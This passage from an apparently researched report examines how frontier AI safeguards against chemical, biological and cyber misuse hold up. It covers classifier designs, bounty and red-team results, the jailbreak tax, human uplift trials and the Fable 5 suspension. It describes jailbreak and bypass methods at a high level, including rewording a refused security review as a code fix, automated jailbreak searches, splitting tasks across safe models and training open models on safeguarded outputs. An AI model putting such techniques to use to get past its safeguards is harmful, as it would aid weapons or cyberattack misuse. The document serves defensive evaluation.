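Anthropic then opened a more practical version to the public for a week in February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's own account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak, but none succeeded until the last two days. The four shared $55,000.

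The rules made the attackers' task easier in two ways. The attackers could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to the goal of the first bounty. In his view, a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues' reasoning is that a non-expert needs reliable, detailed help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a process has ten steps and the attacker gets usable help with each one 60% of the time. The chance of getting help with all ten is

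0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%.

This is a good argument for concentrating on universal jailbreaks when the attacker is a novice. It is much weaker when the attacker is a trained chemist who already knows nine of the steps and needs only the tenth, because Willison's partial jailbreak could be enough.

### Later versions of the classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) re-examined the two-classifier design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found that some attackers could disguise an answer so that it looked harmful only when read with the request. They replaced the request classifier with one that reads the request and the answer together. In the final version, a classifier called a probe, which uses very little compute, reads the protected model's activations throughout each exchange. It passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two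 classifiers' scores.

Combining classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, and the system blocks anything that either one flags. Together they miss 1% of attacks if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they always miss the same ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's judgements overlapped less with an ordinary classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' judgements did with each other, which may explain why combining the probe with an ordinary classifier worked so well.

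People tried to get each version to answer eight questions. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is one that got it to answer all eight.

| Version | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
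| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The red-teamers estimated that the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest version took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one for the second version took 100 hours.

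Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version in 569,000 attempts, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found one with a lot of effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final version either, in about 1,736 hours of attacks. That is good evidence that a typical bounty hunter won't break it quickly, but specialists still might, since they broke the previous version after it had passed the same kind of test.

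The evidence that the final version is more secure than the oldest is also weaker than the table suggests. If both had the same underlying rate of serious vulnerabilities, the red-teamers would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The evidence for the new designs is stronger when all three are combined, with eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts.

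The clearest gain is that the final version needs only about 3.5% of the computing power of the oldest one, which makes it much easier for a provider to run on every conversation.

### The cost in blocked requests

The prototype's 44% refusal rate made it unusable. Sharma and colleagues found that the improved version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues compare that 0.38% with their newest design's 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. But when they compared the designs themselves, the older one blocked only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the reduction can't be due to the newest design. These figures also count every blocked request, including any that should have been blocked.

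Such low rates are possible because few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents. The same approach blocks more legitimate requests in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do many of the same tasks. Anthropic set Fable 5 to block penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its systems, until Anthropic has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic acknowledged many complaints that the safeguards were too broad.

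OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of OpenAI's earlier models. If the safeguards block a harmless request, the user can retry it on a less capable model. Even so, the monitoring system catches a smaller share of OpenAI's difficult test cases in cybersecurity (80.6%) than in biology (94.8%).

Both companies relax the rules for users they have vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as a single model with two levels of safeguards, with Fable as the version for general use. The public version therefore resists jailbreaks partly because it withholds help that many honest users want.

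### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Before Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the US government, AISI, private testing organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. Anthropic said that none of them had found a universal jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. If so, Fable 5 was an exception to AISI's record up to December 2025. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find such a jailbreak eventually.

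OpenAI put a great deal of computing into finding universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol automatically, more than 700,000 hours on a data-centre processor, or about 80 years on a single one. It then measured the best one on CyberGym, the test of finding known software flaws:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
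| Jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, improved safeguards on | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly affected the model's skill, so it was useless only because of the blocking. But the 0% applies only to that attack. AISI's universal jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and building exploits. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI had reported by launch, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

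The two results can't establish whether Fable 5 is better defended than Sol. Anthropic gives only a combined total of hours and doesn't describe what its testers could see, while AISI had unusually detailed access to OpenAI's safeguards. FAR.AI did find that Anthropic's system blocked more plain requests than OpenAI's.

Outsiders have also claimed to have broken Fable 5. Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that its protection against cyberattacks had lasted only days. Pliny the Liberator also claimed a jailbreak, with screenshots from June that Anthropic disputed when SecurityWeek asked about them. In early July, after Fable 5 returned from a suspension, the security researcher Vitto Rivabella claimed a new jailbreak. Red Hot Cyber attributes that story to online rumours in *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026).

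Screenshots can show that a model gave some answers it was meant to withhold, but not that the jailbreak is universal. These claims and Anthropic's statement may therefore both be right, since Anthropic accepts that narrow jailbreaks exist. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests this. It reports an automated test of Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests, with three models voting on each apparent success. Both tested models resisted most attacks, but more got through than the overall figures suggest.

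OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement in the model's own refusals, before any classifier acts, but it doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new attack. OpenAI also retests Astra on jailbreaks from earlier rounds, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). This is a sensible way to prevent old weaknesses from returning, but it can't reveal new ones.

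Gray Swan's estimates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are more recent, but they measure how often single attempts succeed, not the effort of a specialist who spends days on one system. Comparable figures for Claude Fable 5.2 don't seem to be public.

### Why the public record is incomplete

The credibility of a company's report of "no universal jailbreak" depends partly on who is allowed to contradict it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their findings without permission, even after the company has fixed the problem. The companies also judge the severity of each report themselves, by criteria they don't publish.

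Some secrecy is justified because a working jailbreak is dangerous until the provider blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but want the secrecy to end after a fix or a set period, as is traditional for software flaws. They argue that developers have an incentive to play down reports because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he knows the system well and has a stake in how it changes.

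Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

The number of universal jailbreaks on public record is therefore a minimum, and the true number may exceed it most for companies that make reporting hard. But developers sometimes publish results that count against them. OpenAI disclosed that AISI succeeded in every round against GPT-5.6, and Cunningham and colleagues reported that outside experts had broken their third version. Anthropic has also opened an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It requires no secrecy agreement, and researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with the company.

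### Capability barely predicts resistance

AISI tested whether more capable models resist jailbreaks better, using data from a contest it ran with Gray Swan in which people attacked AI agents. It compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the average success rate of a selection of the attacks. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies describes the same data as showing a slight tendency for more capable models to do better, far too small to explain a fortyfold increase in effort.

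He attributes resistance to targeted investment in classifiers and in extra training against jailbreaks. The contest can't establish this, because finding a weak link between capability and resistance doesn't show what explains resistance. Davies's comparison of safeguards within a single model is better evidence. His team took far longer to break the biological safeguards than the others, and a difference in general capability can't explain that because the model was the same.

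Investment may not be the whole reason either. AISI points out that categories of requests that rarely have a harmless purpose are easier to block without annoying honest users, so the same spending should give more protection against biological misuse than against hacking.

GPT-6 Astra is both more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and much better at refusing jailbreaks, but OpenAI credits the better refusals to new training techniques, which fits Davies's account. Greater capability can even make a system easier to attack, if the model can process a language or code that its classifier can't.

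Davies also expects attackers to keep improving. In two years of this work, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defences improved, and he thinks developers are still far from being able to stop a dedicated adversary.

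## What a jailbroken answer is worth to an attacker

A jailbroken model's answer may still be wrong. So an attacker choosing between jailbreaking a proprietary model and downloading a weaker open-weight one needs to know how much of the stronger model's ability remains after the jailbreak.

The loss matters mainly for the proprietary model. Someone with open weights doesn't need a jailbreak because they can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which did not lower gpt-oss-120b's scores on general tests.

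### Answers that comply but don't help

Early research on jailbreaks paid little attention to whether the answers were any good. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack on GPT-4 with a published success rate of 43%, and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They built a judge that scores each answer as

score = (1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*) / 2,

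where *refused* is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but rates only 0.2 for being specific and 0.4 for being convincing scores 0.3. Compared with people's ratings of 1,361 answers, a judge that only looks for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 too high on average, while the new one was 0.01 too high.

A low score can mean that the model was still reluctant or that the jailbreak made it less able. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, an open-weight model whose makers had removed its safety training, so reluctance could not affect the results. They also gave GPT-4o harmless general-knowledge questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to worsen the answers most.

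However, an attacker can choose which jailbreak to use. Only two of the jailbreaks averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o, but picking the best one for each request gave an average of 0.95. A high score is still weak evidence about harder tasks, because Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

Even a specific and convincing answer can contain a mistake that ruins it. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert realistic errors into answers about chemistry. They graded the answers with a checklist of technical terms, the method Anthropic's researchers had used to test their classifiers. The checklist score reflected only 10.5% of the errors. A stricter method, in which a language model compared each part of an answer with reference answers,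 detected 50.9%. Published procedures that experts had verified also scored poorly on the checklist, with about 40% of the listed terms, compared with 82% for answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

FAR.AI's judge also relied partly on a checklist, so some of the universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found may have produced answers that would fail in practice.

### The jailbreak tax

Measuring the loss properly requires questions with known answers, and a version of the model that answers them freely. Dangerous questions rarely meet either condition. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse school mathematics or multiple-choice biology, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked the answers. They define the loss as

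jailbreak tax = (*A* − *J*) / *A*,

where *A* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. Leaving out refusals keeps the tax separate from the attack success rate.

The loss in accuracy from jailbreaking ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally answered 94% of school mathematics questions correctly. One jailbreak, which has another model reword the request repeatedly, lowered its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Fine-tuning the refusals away reduced accuracy very little, so the lost ability was still in the model. There was no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy.

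For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a proprietary model, Nikolić and colleagues relied on its existing refusals. They reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, and Claude refused 93% of them. Some jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. They measured this drop against its accuracy on the same problems reworded around unicorns and magic potions, so the strange subject matter alone can't explain it.

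A jailbroken model's wrong answers can look correct. In one problem about smuggled cargo, a model showed detailed working but answered 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20.

### Whether stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models did not lose less capability than smaller ones when jailbroken. A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion for Claude. The team works at Anthropic, so it could use jailbreaks from the company's bounty programme and from government testers as well as published ones. It tested 28 in total, with questions from five benchmarks of biology and general science.

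When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum effort. Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 did better on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

The two studies probably differ because they used different jailbreaks. The most damaging ones in the 2025 study had another model rewrite the request, which can distort the question, and even a more capable target can't recover information that the rewrite removed. Most jailbreaks in the 2026 study used a fixed rule to disguise the question without changing its content. Zhu and colleagues found that Haiku often failed because it couldn't decode the disguise, while Opus 4.5 usually could.

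The 7.7% figure may understate the loss for many attackers. For each jailbreak and benchmark, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result. An attacker without an answer key couldn't tell which way was best. Multiple-choice tests also give credit for guessing. On a test with four options, a fall from 90% to 83% is a loss of 7.8% of the model's accuracy but 10.8% of its margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

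The loss also depends on the type of task. Averaged over all the models, it was 12.0% on the benchmark that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needed the most. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent on a longer task, and some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. But agents don't always lose much. OpenAI's jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol hardly affected that model's skill at finding software flaws.

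OpenAI's jailbreak came from a very large automated search, and the skill behind a jailbreak may matter more than the task. Zhu and colleagues also tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's automated technique, which reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. On the three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers, it got 92–100% of exchanges about 25 harmful biology requests past the latest classifier. The next-best technique got 84% through on two of those models and reduced accuracy by 10–14%. Some elaborate disguises got 52–92% through but reduced accuracy by about a third, and most of the others rarely got through.

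The jailbreak tax is therefore largest for attackers who lack the skill or money for the best methods. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on it when arguing that a model is safe to release. That seems right for a system that has to withstand experts, but the tax may still give some protection against other attackers, at least until an expert's jailbreak becomes public.

### A worked comparison of the two routes

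The following numbers are invented. A proprietary model solves 80% of the tasks an attacker cares about, but loses a quarter of that ability when jailbroken. An open-weight model solves 55% and loses nothing when the attacker removes its refusals. The jailbroken model solves

80% × (1 − 0.25) = 60%,

so it is still ahead, but its lead has shrunk from 25 points to five. If *P* is the proprietary model's score, *O* the open-weight model's and *L* the share of ability lost, the order reverses when *P*(1 − *L*) falls below *O*. The break-even loss is

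*L* = 1 − *O*/*P* = 1 − 55/80 = 31.25%.

The table applies some of the measured losses to the same invented models.

| Loss under jailbreak | Where the loss comes from | Jailbroken proprietary model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | UK AISI's technique on Opus 4.6 | 78.4% | 55% |
| 7.7% | Average jailbreak on Opus 4.6 | 73.8% | 55% |
| 25% | The invented example | 60% | 55% |
| 31.25% | Break-even | 55% | 55% |
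| 33.1% | Average jailbreak on Haiku 4.5 | 53.5% | 55% |
| 40% | Preliminary agent task on Opus 4.6 | 48% | 55% |

This assumes the jailbreak always gets an answer. FAR.AI's minimum for a universal jailbreak is that it works on 75% of requests. At that rate, if the attacker doesn't try again, the proprietary model in the example solves 45% of the tasks, fewer than the open-weight model, and the break-even loss is only about 8%. The calculation also leaves out the effort of finding the jailbreak and the risk of a ban, both of which favour the open-weight model.

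The break-even point can move quickly when a new open-weight model comes out. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2, from June 2026, scored 21.4%, so a jailbroken GPT-5.5 would have been the better choice unless the jailbreak lowered its score by more than 47%. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. If that figure is comparable, an attacker who wanted exploits no longer had any reason to jailbreak GPT-5.5, even if the jailbreak didn't reduce its ability. A newer proprietary model might still be worth jailbreaking.

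An average over many tasks can also mislead an attacker who needs only one. If the open-weight model can already do that task, the proprietary model's higher average doesn't matter. If only the proprietary model can do it, the attacker may accept even a large loss of performance from the jailbreak, as long as they can test the answers and keep trying. Testing and retrying are much easier with software than with a biological experiment that takes weeks.

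### Uplift in biology

All these measurements assess only the model's answer. To find out whether the answer helps anyone, researchers run randomised trials that assign some people to use AI and others to work without it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of LLM assistance in biology, which ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless stand-in. Everyone had the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

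Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The team had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

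Some of the other results favoured AI. In growing human cells, 68.8% of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the interval includes both no benefit and a doubling.

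Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they were held back partly by a lack of manual skills that are hard to convey in writing. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. The participants had no classifiers to get past, so these errors came from the models' limited ability and not from a jailbreak tax. The paper also shows that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, so a repeat of the trial with current models might find more uplift.

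A smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience a routine task with bacteria. It compared people using a reasoning model with people using only the internet. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier laboratory studies like this one had at most ten participants, too few to measure anything but a huge effect.

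The uplift was much larger on tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI could use several proprietary models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with the usual safeguards on. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio. AI raised accuracy itself from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4.

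On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting all they could from the models. The evidence is weaker than a full trial's because only part of the study was randomised. Ten participants switched between working with and without AI in a fixed order.

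Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But the participants were answering benchmark questions, not asking for help with a weapon, so the models may have been free to answer many of their requests.

The computer study found much more uplift than the laboratory trial. Safeguards can't explain the difference, because they were on in the computer study, while the classifiers were off in the laboratory. The models were also largely from the same generation. A more likely explanation is that answering a question is easier than carrying out the answer by hand. Writing a protocol falls between the two, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible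 protocol for recreating a virus, compared with using the internet alone.

None of this measures how much AI would help a trained biologist, who needs less instruction but could catch more of a model's mistakes.

### Uplift in cybersecurity

The main trial so far found little clear benefit from using AI models for hacking, even though hackers don't need to master laboratory equipment and so might be expected to gain more directly from model answers. UK AISI commissioned the trial from the research organisation RAND, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people with different levels of skill attempted three complete simulated attacks. About half could use proprietary models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

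AI's effects on whether people finished an attack were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. Novices who did finish a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference could also be due to chance. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, so it may have helped them more with starting an attack than with finishing it.

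The models' safeguards were active, and half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal. Of those participants, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measures what a customer with some persistence can get from a safeguarded model. The same models might have provided more uplift without refusals.

These results have also quickly become dated. A companion report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), compares the human participants with AI agents that attempt the attacks themselves. It concludes that AI is now too capable for such simple test settings and that future tests need active defenders. A person who can hand the whole attack to an agent needs much less skill than someone who has to understand and carry out a model's advice.

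*Beyond Automation* (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration-testing exercise, paired them by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to AI. The AI was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, running inside Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The researchers chose this set-up partly because it could help with authorised hacking without frequent safety interruptions, which would also appeal to an attacker. When the agent worked without a person, it failed to gain a foothold on any of the internal machines, so human involvement still seemed to matter.

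None of these trials assigned some people to an open-weight model and others to a proprietary one, so the evidence for choosing between the two routes comes from tests of models without human users. A direct trial would have to be very large to detect a small difference. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the invented example's success rates of 60% and 55%, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group, roughly 20 times as many as in the laboratory trial.

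### Using two models together

An attacker can combine several models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired proprietary Claude 3 models, which refused harmful requests, with weaker open-weight models that mostly complied. They sent Claude only requests it had no reason to refuse, and never jailbroke it. One test, with 300 examples, was to write a working program that contained a specified security flaw.

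| Open-weight model | Best result alone | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus scored 0% alone because it refused. The often-quoted jump from about 3% to 43% is for Llama 2 70B, the most favourable case. Llama 2 13B gained little, probably because it wasn't capable enough to use the help, and Mixtral gained only six points.

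The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4 judged the programs and a language model wrote the tasks. Jones and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes are unlikely to explain the large jumps, which is reasonable for Llama 2 70B but less so for Mixtral. The models are also very old. Today's best open-weight models can do far more alone and so need less help, but today's proprietary models can give more help.

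Later work shows that an attacker can keep benefiting from a proprietary model after losing access to it. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained an open-weight model on a proprietary model's harmless-looking outputs, and it got better at dangerous chemistry. The training closed about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model's original performance and that of the proprietary model without restrictions. More capable proprietary models produced larger gains. Training directly on harmful material worked better, so the safeguards did withhold something of value.

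If the same 40% applied to the invented example, the open-weight model would rise from 55% to

55% + 0.4 × (80% − 55%) = 65%,

and overtake the jailbroken model at 60%. The break-even loss would fall from 31.25% to 18.75%. The real fraction could be quite different, because the 40% comes from eight chemistry tasks and models from 2024. A language model also did the grading, although it agreed with human experts on 88% of the comparisons they checked.

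Better refusals would not have stopped either kind of combination, because the proprietary model did nothing it was meant to refuse. A provider would have to spot the misuse early, from a pattern of innocent-looking requests. Once an attacker has trained an open-weight model on the outputs, closing the account doesn't undo the improvement.

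## Evidence from deployed systems: the Fable 5 suspension and recorded misuse

An innocent-looking request also led to the most public dispute over a jailbreak so far. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to work on insecure code that it had refused to review for security problems. The US government responded with an order that took the model off the market.

### Three days on the market

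Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing. The project gives trusted organisations access for defensive security work.

The fullest public description of what Amazon did comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, who read the researchers' report and whose account Willison (2026) quotes. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the repairs.

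*Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told government officials that researchers had used Fable 5 to get information for cyberattacks. Amazon had a financial interest in Anthropic's success because it is a major investor in the company and sells access to its models.

The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic objected the same day that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. It also argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop all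 new releases of frontier models.

The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* calls this the first known use of export controls to remove AI software, rather than chips or other hardware, from public access. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

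Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and when it does, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Harmless coding and debugging requests are also blocked more often than before. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Fable 5 can still find the same flaws, and that a filter tuned to one known technique doesn't protect against techniques nobody has found yet.

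### Anthropic's replication

During the suspension, Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. It found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tested on this could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested.

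If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that a freely downloadable model didn't. But Anthropic had a flagship product off the market and needed the finding to look minor, and it published neither its method nor its data. It didn't say how many attempts each model needed, and "could produce" is a weak standard because a single success meets it. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten, so it would probably meet that standard within ten attempts, even if Fable 5 succeeded every time.

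Still, the claim is easy to check. Anyone can download Kimi K2.7, and Amazon and the government both had the original report, so a false claim would have been a foolish risk during a negotiation. The claim also fits the results of other tests. The flaws were either already public or planted by the testers, and the best open-weight models were only a few months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks.

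A more serious limitation is that the flaws were so easy to find that they couldn't reveal what was special about Fable 5. Success on a task that Haiku 4.5 can also do is not evidence of abilities that only the strongest models have. The government presumably worried that the same trick would work on harder code and uncover flaws that no other public model could find. Anthropic's account doesn't include a test on code with flaws of that kind. Anthropic states that the technique "did not expose" any abilities unique to Mythos, which leaves open whether it could have.

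There is also some doubt about how harmless the output was. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its 30 June account added the exploit demonstration but still described the whole episode as routine defensive work. Anthropic classes repairing known flaws as benign and developing exploits as high-risk in its list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. Moussouris's description may explain why both labels applied. A script that tests a repair usually has to try to trigger the flaw, so it is also a crude exploit.

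### What the government, Amazon and outside reviewers said

Moussouris rejected the word "jailbreak". She argued that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that a developer can't remove this ability from a model without making it worse at legitimate security work. She is the most useful outside witness because she read the report and has long experience of judging security findings. She built Microsoft's first programme that pays researchers for reporting flaws. Anthropic gave her the report and asked for her opinion, but she told *The Atlantic* that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She did not carry out a second replication.

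Her argument about usefulness is strong, but her conclusion about the word "jailbreak" depends on how it is defined. Fable 5 refused one request, then gave much of the same help in response to a different one. This is a jailbreak in the broad sense, although Anthropic had blocked that help mostly as a precaution.

More than 100 security professionals, including executives from Nvidia, Google and Sophos, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised it. The signatories argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones, so the order took good tools from defenders while adversaries kept improving theirs. Although the letter is good evidence of what defenders wanted, it is a weak basis for judging the bypass itself. Moussouris, who signed it, wrote that professionals were staking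 their reputations on the view that the controls were not worth the damage, "whatever the paper says". Tech Brew quotes security experts who called the issue "significantly overblown".

The government never made a detailed technical case in public. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, posted that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, a letter from Lutnick also recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and collaborate on future releases. The government lifted the controls only after Anthropic had trained the classifier and made these commitments, so lifting them wasn't an admission that the original concern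 was mistaken.

Politics may have contributed to the suspension. In February, the defence secretary had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after talks about military use of Claude broke down. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners in late June, reportedly over similar cybersecurity concerns, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

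Amazon's assessment of Anthropic's replication does not seem to be public. Amazon helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence, then joined Anthropic, Microsoft and Google in drafting a way to grade such findings.

Public evidence suggests that the 19-day suspension kept almost nothing from attackers, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were available throughout and could provide the same help that Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. The order makes more sense as a precaution against a broader version of the bypass, but nobody has published evidence that one existed.

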